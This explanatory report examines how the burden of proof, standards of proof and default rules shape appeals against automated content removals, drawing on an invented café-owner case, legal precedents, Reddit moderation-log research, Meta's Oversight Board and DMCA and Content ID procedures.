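# Burden of proof and appeal design when AI systems remove content and accounts

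## What a burden of proof is, and how a removal and an appeal work

Content moderation is the enforcement of an online platform's rules on what its users may post. When a platform finds a breach, it can delete the post, show it to fewer people or suspend the account behind it. Users put billions of items on Facebook and Instagram every day, according to *How technology detects violations*, a 2023 page by Meta, which owns both. Meta removes millions of posts and accounts daily, most of them automatically. *Accounting for Trust and Safety*, a 2026 paper by Meta researchers Agarwal, Sohi and Cornelison, reports that automated systems now decide essentially every item within their scope unless the law requires a human, and that people have moved from deciding cases to sampling decisions and measuring quality.

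Even a very accurate system makes many mistakes at that volume. Precision is the share of removals that were correct, so at 99% precision, a million removals include 10,000 wrong ones. Most platforms therefore let the affected person appeal, or ask for a second decision. The appeal usually depends on a factual question, such as whether the post broke the rule. One side has to win even when there is little or no evidence. A burden of proof is the rule that determines which side loses if nobody shows the disputed fact.

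Lawyers developed the burden of proof for courts, but Hay's *Allocating the Burden of Proof*, a 1997 economic analysis of litigation, points out that the question of who should bear it arises wherever an adjudicator depends on the parties for the facts, such as in firms with internal grievance procedures. A platform that hears complaints about its own removals is such a firm. Where it places the burden affects how many of its errors come to light, whether a person ever reviews them, and whether users think an appeal is worth the trouble.

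### A post, its removal and the appeal

In an invented case, a café owner gets a message on Thursday from a stranger who threatens to smash up her stall at Saturday's street market. She posts a screenshot captioned only "Charming" to warn the other stallholders. The platform's rules forbid threats of violence but let users quote a threat to condemn it.

Within seconds a classifier, a model that scores how likely content is to break a rule, gives the post 0.94. The platform automatically removes content that scores above its confidence threshold, which it has set at 0.90, so the post disappears. Scoring and removing are separate steps. Meta's *How enforcement technology works* (2022) describes a model that predicts whether a post is, say, hate speech, and a separate system that determines whether to delete it, demote it or send it to a human reviewer. Removing a post that scores 0.94 is a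 policy choice, and a more cautious platform could have sent the same post to a person. Meta has thousands of reviewers, who handle cases where the technology misses something or needs more input, according to Meta's *How review teams work*.

The café owner then gets a notice. In many systems it links to an appeals channel, according to *User Appeals*, a guide from the Trust and Safety Professional Association (TSPA). Because the link is specific to one violation, the platform can fill in most of the data itself. The link may lead to a single button or a text field. With a button, she can object but cannot explain that a stranger sent her the threat. A text field lets her explain, but it takes up the platform's time and lets people enter falsehoods and abuse. Many users also doubt that anyone will act on what they write.

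Platforms usually review appeals with the same tools and structures they used for the original decision. Some repeat the original review as closely as they can, with little or no new information. This keeps the two decisions consistent, but the TSPA warns that a fault in the original process can then produce the same wrong answer twice. Others show the reviewer the user's explanation and history, along with any policy changes since the original decision. Even then, the review is not independent, since it relies on the same platform policy, training and tools, as Agarwal and colleagues note.

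The reviewer may be a person or an automated system. According to the TSPA, automation in appeals is often limited to sorting the queue, deciding the cases with the lowest impact and turning away users who have abused the system. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, updated in March 2026, says the company will move to AI-first enforcement where its newer models consistently outperform the existing systems in tests, but people will still make the final decision on appeals over disabled accounts. The document doesn't include the same commitment for appeals over a single post, like the café owner's.

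At the end of an appeal, the platform restores the post or upholds the removal. An appeal can also fail without any decision on the post itself, for instance because the user filed it too late.

### The two errors

If the rules allow the café owner to quote the threat, she has suffered a wrongful removal, meaning that the platform took down content that did not break the rule it applied. The opposite error is a missed violation, where content or an account that broke a rule stays up. Meta uses the example of a misleading image about public health to show how close the two errors can be. One person takes a screenshot of the image that includes the menu bar, and another changes two words so that the headline becomes true. Software that is too aggressive removes the corrected version, along with millions of other harmless posts. Software that is not aggressive enough fails to recognise the screenshot.

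For a given model, raising the confidence threshold for removal reduces wrongful removals but misses more violations. A better model can reduce both errors. Meta reports that in early tests its newer systems caught more than twice as much adult sexual solicitation as human reviewers did, and cut the rate of mistakes by over 60%.

People are more likely to appeal a wrongful removal than a failure to remove. The café owner knows that her post is gone and has a reason to object. When a real threat stays up, somebody has to notice and report it, and only some platforms let the reporter appeal a refusal to act.

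### Four rules that can each change the result

Whoever decides the café owner's appeal works under four rules, even if nobody has written them down. The burden of producing evidence is the duty to give the decider material, such as the removed post or an explanation of its context. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decider, and whoever carries it loses when the evidence is evenly balanced. "Burden of proof" covers both. The standard of proof is how sure the decider must be before finding a violation, and it can be stated as a probability. The default rule determines what happens to the post while the dispute is open or when a party does not respond.

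Changing any one of these, with the others held fixed, can reverse what happens to her:

| Rule that changes | Where the appeal stands | She loses if | She wins if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burden of producing evidence | The reviewer has the screenshot and "Charming", and nothing on who wrote the threat | She must supply the context | The platform must supply evidence that the threat is hers |
| Burden of persuasion | She has explained herself, and the reviewer finds both accounts equally likely | She must convince the reviewer | The platform must convince the reviewer |
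| Standard of proof | The platform must convince, and the reviewer thinks a violation 70% likely | The standard is "more likely than not" | The standard is 90% |
| Default rule | The reviewer will rule for her on Monday, two days after the market | The post stays down until the ruling | The post stays up until the ruling |

The burden of persuasion matters more as the standard of proof rises. Under a "more likely than not" standard, it decides only exact ties, which are rare. But suppose that whoever carries it must make the reviewer 90% sure. If the platform carries it, the post is restored unless a violation is at least 90% likely, whereas if the café owner carries it, the post stays down unless a violation is at most 10% likely. When the likelihood falls between those figures, as it could in most cases of ambiguous speech, the outcome depends only on who carries the burden.

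The standard of proof doesn't settle who has to bring evidence. Even if a platform must be 90% sure, it doesn't follow that the user should win when there is no evidence. *Burdens of Proof in Civil Litigation* (Hay and Spier, 1997) explains why with a lawsuit in which both sides have the same undisputed videotape and both expect the plaintiff to win if nobody plays it. A defendant whom the tape cleared would play it, so a court that sees no tape can conclude that the tape shows the defendant is liable, whether the standard is 1% or 99%.

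One can draw the same inference when a platform could send a removed post to an outside reviewer but does not. Courthouse News reports that Appeals Centre Europe, a body that reviews platform decisions, has ruled for users more than 7,000 times because platforms did not supply the evidence it requested. The parallel is loose, though, because Hay and Spier assume that presenting the evidence costs little compared with what is at stake, while a platform may stay silent because one post is not worth an employee's time.

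### Grounds for placing the burden

Hay and Spier treat the burden as a way of saving money. In their model the party that carries it presents evidence only when the evidence supports that party. The opponent, who wins if nothing turns up, presents none. So if the platform carries the burden, somebody pays for evidence only when the post did break the rule, and if the user carries it, only when the post did not. Write p for the probability of a violation. The platform should then carry the burden when

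p × (platform's cost of showing a violation) < (1 − p) × (user's cost of showing that there was none).

This inequality includes two of the classic grounds for assigning the burden of proof: who holds the evidence, since that party can show it more easily, and whose claim is more likely to be true.

Suppose, for illustration, that 95% of removals are correct and that showing her side costs the user ten times what it costs the platform. The left side of the formula is then 0.95 and the right side 0.5, so the user should carry the burden. Her cost would have to be more than 19 times the platform's to reverse that. But the formula should use the share of appealed removals that were correct, not the share of all removals. The TSPA says that people who appeal usually believe sincerely that they broke no rule, and that appeals lean heavily towards decisions users see as mistakes. If only 60% of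 appealed removals were correct, the burden would shift to the platform once the user's cost was just over one and a half times the platform's. At ten times, the platform should carry the burden on appeal, even if 95% of its removals overall are correct.

An objection reveals less when it is easier to make. Hay considers an extreme case where plaintiffs know whether their claims are sound and every claim goes to judgment. Nobody then brings a bad claim, so the cheapest arrangement puts the burden on the defendant, who never has any evidence to present. This conclusion is weaker when claimants are unsure whether their claims are sound or hope to extract a settlement. One-click appeals bring in many unsure claimants. The TSPA observes that many more people appeal when it takes a single button, even if they have little chance of winning.

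The platform can reply that the score is itself evidence. Hay and Spier accept that a strong signal can shift the burden. For instance, when a surgeon has left an implement inside a patient, courts make the surgeon show that there was no negligence. In their worked example, where the plaintiff's costs are 50% higher than the defendant's and 90% of people comply with the law, the plaintiff keeps the burden unless a breach is more than six times as likely as compliance to have produced the signal. A score of 0.94 might meet that threshold, depending on what information the classifier has. Here it scored a picture of a threat, which looks much the same whether the person posting it wrote the threat or received it.

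Hay also considers the social harm of errors, since saving on evidence doesn't help if the outcomes are bad. The worse a mistake against one party would be, the stronger the case for giving the burden to the other. Kaplow's *Burden of Proof* (2012) applies a similar concern to the standard of proof, which divides errors between mistaken liability and mistaken exoneration. Kaplow finds the usual justifications for legal standards weak and compares courts with doctors, who should decide on surgery by weighing its benefit to the sick against its harm to the healthy, not just by asking whether the disease is more likely than not. High stakes alone don't determine the right standard, because multiplying the harm on both sides by the same factor leaves the balance unchanged.

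A platform choosing a standard of proof therefore has to weigh the harm of taking down a genuine warning about Saturday's market against the harm of leaving up a real threat. A standard that suits threats may not suit spam. Kaplow also counts the effect on people who never end up in a dispute, because the prospect of liability deters harmful acts and the risk of mistaken liability discourages harmless ones.

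The expense of presenting evidence also matters. Hay and Spier assume that each party will present evidence whenever it must to win, but a café owner may not bother for one post. Hay allows for parties who give up because evidence costs them too much. In that model, a larger stake for one party favours placing the burden on the other, which suggests that a suspended business account calls for a different rule from a deleted joke. The model is less reassuring when the stakes are small, because a user who gives up saves everyone money but leaves the error in place.

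In *A Primary Activity Approach to Proof Burdens*, Sanchirico (2008) starts from how litigation affects behaviour beforehand, and finds that when a dispute concerns one party's conduct, placing the burden on the other party gives the strongest incentives. Appeals usually concern the user's conduct, so on this ground the platform should carry the burden.

None of these grounds puts everything on one side in the café owner's case. The platform holds the post, the score and the rule, and can produce all three with almost no effort. Only she knows what she meant by the screenshot and how she got it. A sensible division is for the platform to produce its material first and the user to add context second, with the burden of persuasion staying on the platform throughout. American discrimination suits follow a similar sequence. Once employees show that an employer treated them differently from comparable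 colleagues, the employer must produce evidence of another reason. The division fails if the appeal form has only a button, because the user must then provide context but has no way to do so.

### State censors and private platforms

American constitutional law puts the burden of proof on the censor. In *Speiser v. Randall* (1958), the U.S. Supreme Court considered a California property-tax exemption for veterans. From 1954, applicants had to swear that they did not advocate overthrowing the government by force. The veterans in the case struck out the oath and lost the exemption. The Court assumed for the sake of argument that California could deny the exemption to people whose advocacy was criminal, but it objected to making a veteran persuade the assessor, and afterwards a judge, that he was not such a person.

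Justice Brennan reasoned that fact-finders make mistakes and the line between lawful and unlawful speech is fine, so a speaker who must prove that his words were lawful will "steer far wider of the unlawful zone" than one against whom the state must prove its case. Such a speaker also has to prove a negative, that his words were not unlawful.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended this to film in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965). Maryland required exhibitors to submit films to a board of censors. A Baltimore exhibitor showed a film without submitting it, and the state convicted him even though it conceded that the film would have got a licence. The Court reversed the conviction. It held that the censor must prove that a film is unprotected and must, within a short fixed period, either license it or go to court. Any restraint before a judge rules must be brief.

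Much of the opinion is about the effects of delay. In Maryland a disapproved film could not be shown during the appeal, and in the only reported case that gave a duration, the first judicial ruling took four months and the final one six. An exhibitor's stake in a single film might not justify so long an appeal, so the censor's decision could be final in practice. Maryland's highest court had reversed the board in every reported case, though the Court could cite only three. That is an overturn rate (the share of decided appeals in which the original decision is reversed) of 100%.

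Neither ruling binds a private platform. The Congressional Research Service explains that the First Amendment restrains Congress and the state governments, and it can protect a private company's own editorial choices about the speech it hosts. Florida and Texas each passed a law to limit those choices and to require platforms to give users reasons for removing or altering their posts. Trade associations for the platforms challenged both laws, and in *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024) the U.S. Supreme Court held that neither appeals court had examined the full range of the laws' applications.

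The First Amendment therefore does not stop an American platform from making its users prove their innocence, as California did with its veterans. Any burdens platforms carry come from their own policies or from statutes such as the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires them to give reasons and offer appeals. Brennan's argument about caution still partly applies. A deleted post is a much lighter penalty than a conviction, and the café owner can post elsewhere, but after a platform removes one of her warnings, she may well hesitate to post another.

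### Six questions for every case

Platforms, courts and outside bodies combine these rules in many ways. Six questions are enough to tell the combinations apart.

1. **Who must act first?** Under *Freedman* the censor had to go to court. The café owner has to find the link and click it.
2. **Who must produce evidence?** The answer can differ for the post, the rule and the context.
3. **How sure must the decider be?** This includes who loses a tie.
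4. **What happens on silence?** A user may never explain, or a platform may never send the file. There are also the days before anybody has ruled, when the post is either up or down.
5. **Who reviews?** It could be the same model again, an employee with the same rulebook, or an outsider.
6. **Who pays?** The procedure costs money, and so does a mistake. If the café owner's post comes back on Monday, she has borne the whole cost of that one.

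## Appeals to human decision-makers: Reddit moderators and Meta's Oversight Board

In the simplest kind of appeal, a person reviews the decision. On Reddit, a discussion site made up of communities called subreddits, the reviewers are unpaid volunteers working through a constant stream of comments. Meta's Oversight Board, an independent body with 21 members, publishes reasoned decisions on a few dozen cases a year. Reddit's logs show how often people disagree about a removal, and the Board's record shows how much very careful review can do about that disagreement.

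### Asking Reddit's moderators to reconsider

Volunteers make the vast majority of content decisions on Reddit, as Alipour, Phadke and colleagues note in *The Gray Area* (2026). Bots such as AutoModerator help, for instance by removing comments that contain a word on a list. A user whose comment is removed can write to the subreddit's moderators. One bot's notice, reproduced in the study, invites users to contact the moderators with "any questions or concerns". It does not tell users what they need to show, how sure the moderators must be or when to expect an answer.

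Under a harsh default rule announced in the same notice, the moderators of that subreddit were sending every comment to the spam filter because they feared intervention by Reddit's staff, who can shut down a subreddit or replace its moderators. Commenters there were in much the same position as Maryland's film exhibitors, who could not show a film until the censor approved it.

Users and moderators argue over removals in private, but some subreddits publish logs of moderation actions, which show when moderators disagree with one another. Alipour and colleagues collected five years of logs from 24 of these subreddits, stopping when ChatGPT came out in November 2022 in case it changed how people moderate. They kept only approvals and removals, which left 4.3 million actions by 783 people and 67 bots on 3.7 million comments. They counted a comment as disputed when at least two moderators took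 opposing actions on it.

Disputed cases account for 13.5% of the actions. Of these, 46% involved at least one bot, but by another count in the same paper, 87% of disputed sequences began with a bot and ended with a person. Alipour and colleagues do not reconcile the two figures.

The bots erred mostly toward removal. When a bot acted first in a disputed case, it removed the comment 95% of the time, whereas people who acted first approved it 69% of the time. Some of the filters were crude. One that enforced a ban on transgender topics searched for the letters "tren" and caught a comment containing the word "entrenched". Mistakes like this are the easiest for a human reviewer to fix, and the Digital Services Act does not let platforms decide internal complaints by automated means alone.

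One in seven is not an overturn rate for appeals, because the logs don't record whether a user's message prompted a reversal. A bot's wrongful removal also counts as undisputed if nobody rechecked it. Many reversals are routine, as when moderators take down a whole thread and later reinstate it. The sample is mostly political and controversial subreddits that chose to publish their logs, so the rate elsewhere on Reddit could be quite different.

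### What people disagree about

Moderators gave an interpretable reason for only 594,000 of the 3.7 million comments, about one in six. Among those, trolling made up almost 10% of disputed cases and 5% of undisputed ones. Hate speech, harassment and brigading, where users of one subreddit go to another in numbers to sway its discussions, also made up a larger share of disputed cases, as did suicide, which hardly appeared among undisputed ones. Moderators rarely disagreed about links or about formatting rules, such as limits on title length, which leave little room for judgment.

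Alipour and colleagues then measured how far the words of a comment helped a language model to predict the moderators' final decision. For a comment x and a final decision y, the score is

log₂ p(y | x) − log₂ p(y),

where p(y | x) is the probability the model gives to that decision after reading the comment, and p(y) is the probability it gives without reading it. Suppose approval and removal are equally common. If the model gives the actual decision 80% after reading the comment, the score is about 0.68. If it gives 40%, the score is about −0.32, and reading the comment has misled it.

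Disputes among people scored lower than undisputed human decisions at almost every point in the distribution, while cases where people had corrected a bot scored higher. This fits the examples, since anyone who reads the "entrenched" comment can see the mistake, but rereading a suspected troll's comment may not help.

Six language models showed a similar pattern when they had to approve or remove comments using the subreddit's description and rules. The best, Llama 70B, had a macro-F1 score of 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 on cases where people corrected bots, and 0.51 on disputes among people. A perfect score is 1, and guessing on a balanced set gives about 0.5.

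The evidence from Alipour and colleagues does not fully support their argument that better models may not solve the problem because the cases are intrinsically hard. The models they tested are older than today's best and performed poorly even on the easy cases, and the difficulty score depends on the kind of model used to read the comments. The models also judged each comment without the surrounding conversation. A comment that is ambiguous in isolation may be clear to someone who has read the thread or heard from the commenter.

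### When the text does not show intent

Suppose a newcomer to a climate forum asks why it snowed in April. A sincere person and a troll could type the same question. A moderator who sees only the comment may think there is a 60% chance that it's trolling and have no way to become more certain.

Disagreement among reviewers limits what a standard of proof can do. When competent people read the same comment and reach opposite conclusions, no honest reviewer could be even 70% certain. Under a 90% standard, the outcome would then depend only on who carries the burden of persuasion, as it did for the café owner. Raising the standard from 70% to 95% would change nothing, because whoever carries the burden would lose under either.

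Adding reviewers who decide by majority vote helps less than one might expect. Suppose that 60% of a subreddit's moderators would remove the snow comment and that they vote independently. One moderator removes it 60% of the time, a majority of three 65% of the time and a majority of five 68% of the time. Requiring all three to agree cuts removals to 22%, because any one of them can block it. This places a heavy burden of proof on the side that wants removal, without anyone having to state that burden as a percentage.

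Real reviewers are not independent either. In a Nigerian case that the Oversight Board later decided, three Meta moderators reviewed a video of men beaten for allegedly being gay, and it stayed up. The video broke four of Meta's rules, according to *From Bold Experiment to Essential Institution*, the Board's review of its first five years.

On Reddit, seniority probably explains only part of how disputes between moderators end. In 11,587 pairs of contradictory actions by two human moderators, the one who reversed a colleague had served 51 days longer on average, a small gap among moderators whose start dates span more than a decade.

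Some disagreements are about what a rule covers. Two moderators may agree on what a user meant and still differ on whether it counts as harassment. A burden of proof can't resolve that, because no fact is missing. Somebody has to interpret the rule, and the Oversight Board spends much of its time on decisions like this.

### How a case goes through the Oversight Board

Meta, then called Facebook, announced the Oversight Board in 2018, and the Board chose its first cases in 2020. Users must exhaust Meta's own appeals before appealing to the Board, according to the Board's *How we do our work*. Since April 2021 they have also been able to challenge Meta's refusal to remove someone else's post, so the Board can review missed violations as well as wrongful removals. Meta can also refer cases to the Board.

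Members of the Oversight Board take three-month turns on a committee that picks cases by majority vote. According to Lawfare, the committee may turn down Meta's ordinary referrals, but the Board must accept urgent ones and decide them within 30 days. The Board gives priority to cases that could affect many users, are critical to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies, but the likelihood that Meta was wrong is not a listed criterion.

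A five-member panel, including at least one member from the region concerned, then takes the case. The Board publishes a description of the case and invites public comments. The user can submit arguments for restoring the post (Fortune, 2021), and the Board has 90 days from selection to decide. Even if the Board selected the café owner's case, it would probably rule long after Saturday's market.

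The Board has also pressed Meta to hear from users earlier. On its recommendation, Meta began letting people explain their posts when they appeal in 2023. In February 2024, more than seven million people appealed removals under Meta's hateful conduct rules, and 80% of them added context. The option now covers all of Meta's content rules, although the Board gives no figure for how often these explanations change the result.

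The Oversight Board gets evidence from Meta by asking the company questions. The Board says it relies on Meta's cooperation for this and "never gets as much access or influence as it would like". The EU's dispute bodies have more leverage, because they can rule for the user when a platform sends nothing.

The panel tests Meta's decision against the company's own policies, values and human rights commitments. To assess the human rights commitments, it often uses a three-part test from the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, as the digital rights organisation SMEX (2026) points out. The rule behind a restriction must be clear and accessible (legality), and the restriction must pursue a legitimate aim and be necessary and proportionate to it.

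Every part of this test is about the restriction, so the user doesn't have to show that the post was valuable. Meta should restore the post if it cannot justify removing it. In effect, Meta carries the burden of persuasion, although the Board doesn't specify a burden or a percentage standard of proof when it describes its work.

A dispute over the Arabic word "shaheed", loosely translated as "martyr", shows how the test applies to a presumption. Meta removed posts that used the word near the name of a person or group it had designated as dangerous. The rule presumed that all such posts glorified terrorists or other dangerous actors, and users could not rebut this by explaining what they meant. In 2024 the Board found the presumption false, since the word has many meanings and isn't always praise, and Meta relaxed the rule. Among posts with over 50,000 views, the Board's data team later found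 a 19.5% rise in the daily number containing the word. This is a before-and-after comparison, so news events may account for some of the rise.

The Board's ruling on a post binds Meta unless carrying it out could break the law. In 2023 Meta carried out the rulings within seven days of publication, according to the Oversight Board's *2023 Annual Report* (2026). Policy recommendations, such as the one on "shaheed", are not binding, but Meta must respond to them publicly within 60 days.

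### Half a million appeals and 65 decisions

The Oversight Board received 558,235 appeals in 2024, up from 398,597 in 2023, and issued 65 decisions, according to its *2024 Annual Report* (2025). That is roughly one decision for every 8,600 appeals. Rules on bullying, violent speech and hateful conduct account for 56% of the appeals from users who wanted content restored. A lot depends on what the speaker meant under these rules, and such cases resemble the ones that divide Reddit's moderators.

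Of the 65 published decisions, 31 were summary decisions, which the Board issues when Meta concedes a mistake after the Board selects a case. In 2023, 29 of 53 were summary decisions, and in 2022 Meta reversed itself in almost two-thirds of the selected cases, as Engadget's *Meta's Oversight Board says the company's rules are (slowly) changing* reported.

These reversals suggest that the earlier reviews often lacked attention more than evidence, because Meta reached a different answer about the same post once outsiders were watching. But the Board does not choose cases at random, so these figures do not show that Meta would reverse itself on half of the other 558,000.

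The same caution applies to the Board's best-known figure, that it overturned Meta's original decision in around 90% of its 2023 cases. If that figure includes all 29 summary decisions, the Board overturned Meta in about 19 of the other 24 decisions, or roughly four in five.

The answers to the six questions differ on almost every point:

| Question | Reddit moderators | Oversight Board |
|---|---|---|
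| Who must act first? | The user writes to the moderators, though a moderator may reverse a removal unasked | The user, after losing Meta's own appeal, unless Meta refers the case |
| Who must produce evidence? | Nobody formally; moderators have the comment, and the user can explain it | The user may argue the case, and Meta answers the Board's questions |
| How sure must the decider be? | The bot's notice gives no standard; the last moderator to act prevails | No percentage, but Meta's restriction has to pass the human rights test |
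| What happens on silence? | The last action stands, which after a bot's removal means the comment stays down | Meta's decision stands unless the Board picks the case |
| Who reviews? | A volunteer from the same team | Five Board members, with ratification by the full Board |
| Who pays? | Volunteers give the time, and the user misses the conversation | Meta funds the Board through a trust, and the user bears the delay |

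The two systems differ greatly in cost. Alipour and colleagues cite an estimate that volunteer moderation on Reddit is worth at least $3.4 million a year. In 2024 Meta added $30 million to the trust that pays for the Board, though that money helps fund it through 2027.

### One post or a principle

Before the Board heard its first case, member Michael McConnell told Fortune (2020), "We're going to have to select just a few." In response to the criticism that it helps hardly anyone, the Board says that each ruling defends "not just one post but a principle" and that its recommendations reach people who never appealed.

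There is some evidence that one careful decision can do more than thousands of hurried ones when speech comes in recognisable types. During protests in Iran in 2022, Meta removed posts with the slogan "marg bar Khamenei", which literally means "death to Khamenei", the country's supreme leader. The Oversight Board read it in context as "down with Khamenei" and Meta agreed to allow it, after which Instagram posts using the slogan rose by 29%. The ruling created a presumption in favour of everyone who used the phrase at those protests, so reviewers no longer had to judge each speaker's intent, which they could rarely do.

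Other gains look small next to Meta's millions of daily removals. After the Board criticised its removal of breast cancer awareness posts, Meta introduced new and updated classifiers that prevented the automatic removal of 3,500 posts over two 30-day periods.

A principle also does little to help someone whose case depends on a particular fact. The rules already favor the café owner, but she needs somebody to find out who wrote the message, and a ruling in another user's case wouldn't establish that. If the Board doesn't pick her appeal, Meta's decision stands, however doubtful it was.

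The Board's influence is also harder to measure than its summaries suggest. In its five-year review, the Board says Meta has implemented 75% of more than 300 recommendations. Its annual report for 2024 reaches a similar figure, 74%, only by counting recommendations still in progress and those that Meta describes as work it already does. By August 2025, published information confirmed that Meta had fully or partly implemented 107 of 317 recommendations.

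The Board also cannot make Meta disclose how often its enforcement decisions are wrong. After a case about mistaken removals of posts on abortion, the Board recommended that Meta regularly publish the data it uses to assess how accurately it enforces its rule on violence and incitement. Meta has not provided this data, which would help show whether the mistakes were isolated or systemic.

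## Copyright takedowns: the American counter-notice and the German presumption for uploaders

Reddit's moderators and the Oversight Board mostly argue about what a speaker meant, while copyright disputes more often depend on who made a recording and whether the uploader had permission to use it. Nobody can answer those questions by watching the video. YouTube explains in its copyright transparency report for the second half of 2023 that it cannot settle ownership questions because it is "not a court of law".

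Copyright procedures avoid involving a judge for as long as possible by setting out a series of steps, and whoever fails to take the next one loses. In the United States, the platform takes the upload down and the uploader has to act to get it back, while in Germany many uploads stay up unless the copyright owner acts to remove them.

### Section 512, move by move

The American rules are in section 512 of the copyright statute, which Congress added in 1998 through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA). It gives platforms a safe harbour, meaning protection from paying damages for their users' infringements, if they help copyright owners to remove infringing material. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Section 512 of Title 17* sets out the sequence:

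1. **Notice.** The copyright owner or an agent sends the platform a signed notice that identifies the work and the upload. It must state a good-faith belief that neither the owner nor the law permits the use.
2. **Removal.** The platform must remove the upload "expeditiously" and promptly tell the uploader. There is no fixed number of days, though large platforms have to move faster than small ones.
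3. **Counter-notice.** The uploader can state, under penalty of perjury, a good-faith belief that the removal was due to mistake or misidentification. The counter-notice must include the uploader's name, address and telephone number, and consent to be sued in a federal court.
4. **Waiting period.** The platform sends the counter-notice to the claimant. It must restore the upload after no fewer than 10 and no more than 14 business days.
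5. **Lawsuit.** The upload stays down if the claimant tells the platform within that period that it has sued the uploader.

The burden falls on the uploader first. The claimant can assert infringement without submitting evidence, and if the uploader does nothing, the material stays down permanently. A counter-notice shifts the burden to the claimant, who must then sue to keep the material down. In court, the claimant must prove ownership and copying, while an uploader who relies on fair use, the American exception for purposes such as criticism and news reporting, must prove that it applies.

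After *Freedman*, Maryland's film censors also had to go to court, but their duty arose as soon as they objected to a film. A copyright claimant has no such duty until the uploader sends a counter-notice. The material stays offline for two weeks even if the uploader does so within an hour.

Under the American procedure, the claimant swears under penalty of perjury only that it is authorised to act for the copyright owner. It needs a good-faith belief that the upload infringes, but does not have to swear to it, whereas the uploader must swear to a belief that the removal was a mistake. Either side can owe damages for a false statement only if it knew the statement was false, and a company whose software misidentifies a song can usually say that it did not know.

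The process burdens uploaders more than claimants in other ways too. To file a counter-notice, an anonymous critic has to give their name and address to the company they criticised. The owner of an American work must register the copyright before suing, but can send a notice without registering it or hiring a lawyer. Every notice counts against the uploader, because platforms must close the accounts of repeat infringers to keep their safe harbour.

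The platform has little reason to resist a notice. It may refuse to act on one, but it then risks liability for the infringement. If it removes lawful material in good faith, section 512 protects it from the uploader's claims, provided that it follows the counter-notice steps. A platform that removes material on its own initiative, because infringement is apparent, can keep its safe harbour without telling the uploader, who may never learn that there is anything to contest.

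### What the notices looked like

The best-known test of this system predates most of today's automation. For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield surveyed and interviewed platforms and copyright owners, then examined a random sample of 1,826 removal requests. The sample came from more than 108 million requests that Lumen, a public archive of takedown notices, had collected over six months in 2013. Nearly all of them concerned links in Google's web search.

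In 4.2% of the sample, the material at the link was clearly not the work the claimant had named, which would be about 4.5 million of all 108 million requests. Other doubts arose in 28.4%, for example because the notice did not properly identify the work or the use might have been fair. In a separate set of requests to Google Image Search, mostly from individuals and small businesses, 70% raised serious questions, though one sender had filed more than half of them. Without that sender, the share was still over a third.

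The platforms in the study reported that counter-notices were rare, and some had hardly seen any. Uploaders therefore contested very few of the many doubtful requests. But the study does not give a rate of wrongful removal, because the researchers judged each request on its face and could not check private licences. A request that omits a detail may still concern a pirated film.

Google Search received over five billion removal requests in 2025, more than twenty times the 2013 pace, according to TorrentFreak's *A DMCA “Bot War”*. One sender, Link-Busters, drove most of the growth. Many of the links were not in Google's index, so those requests could not have removed anything from its results. The 2016 percentages may no longer hold, but nobody at Google or the senders reads each request individually.

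### Content ID: the claimant rules on the dispute

YouTube handles most copyright claims before they reach section 512. Its Content ID system compares every upload with reference files from copyright owners. According to YouTube's *Learn about Content ID claims*, a match automatically produces a claim that blocks the video, runs advertisements on it for the owner's benefit or only tracks its audience, depending on the owner's settings.

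TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025* reports that Content ID made 14% more claims that year than the year before. The claims came from only 4,454 copyright owners, who accounted for 99.48% of all copyright actions on YouTube. Owners chose to take the advertising money in over 90% of cases, so most of these disputes are about income, with the video staying up throughout.

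A match shows that two recordings are alike but doesn't establish who owns them. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune*, tested Content ID by uploading several thousand videos in private mode. They found the technology advanced but criticized the institutional arrangements around it. In an example YouTube gives, a news channel submitted a reference file containing NASA's public-domain footage of a Mars rover, and the system then made claims against other channels that had used the same footage, including NASA's own.

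An uploader who objects can file a dispute, which goes to the claimant. The claimant has 30 days to release or reinstate the claim, and the claim lapses if the claimant does not respond. If the claimant reinstates it, the uploader can appeal. The claimant then has seven days and can keep the claim only by filing a formal removal request, which brings the dispute under section 512. Uploaders whose videos have been blocked may be able to skip the dispute and appeal directly.

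In the first two rounds, the claimant rules on the uploader's objection. The uploader is protected only by the deadline and by the growing demands on a claimant who persists, though these have some effect. In 2025, uploaders disputed 12.8 million claims, or 0.51%, and won 67.42% of the disputes, down from 70% in 2024. Those who appealed won 75% of the time. Only 10,698 claims reached the counter-notice stage, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

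The two-thirds success rate does not show how many disputed claims were wrong. YouTube counts a dispute as won if the claimant releases the claim or lets the 30 days run out, so a win may mean that the claim was wrong or only that the claimant did not bother to defend it, and no one has ruled on which. The 0.51% dispute rate does not show how many claims were wrong either, since people may leave a claim alone because it is right or because a few cents of advertising revenue do not matter to them. If only 1% of the undisputed claims in 2025 were wrong, that would be about 25 million errors, nearly three times the number of claims that uploaders defeated.

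In the second half of 2023, claimants rejected 1.4 million disputes, and uploaders appealed only 6% of these. Yet 54% of all appeals succeeded, a figure that includes appeals that skipped the dispute stage. The 1.3 million disputes that uploaders did not appeal were probably weaker on average. But an appeal can also end in a formal removal and a copyright strike, a penalty mark against the channel, so an uploader with a good case might not want to risk that over one video.

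### YouTube's gate before the lawsuit

In law, a counter-notice is the uploader's strongest option, because the claimant must then sue to keep the material down. But YouTube reviews each counter-notice first, and it accepted fewer than a quarter of those filed against removals from the second half of 2023. It also asks for a clear explanation of why the uploader has the right to use the material, which section 512 does not require. In this report's terms, YouTube has added a burden of producing evidence.

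YouTube has good reasons to check counter-notices. Some uploaders write that they "gave credit to the copyright owner", which is not permission, and others leave out the address that a claimant would need to sue them. YouTube also checks removal requests, and found that over 6% of those from its public web form were likely false claims of ownership. But it rejected only about 13% of the requests from that form as abusive, invalid or covered by an exception, compared with 76% of counter-notices. Part of that gap may come from inexperienced uploaders filling in an unfamiliar legal form. Because YouTube rejects most counter-notices, most claimants never have to decide whether to go to court.

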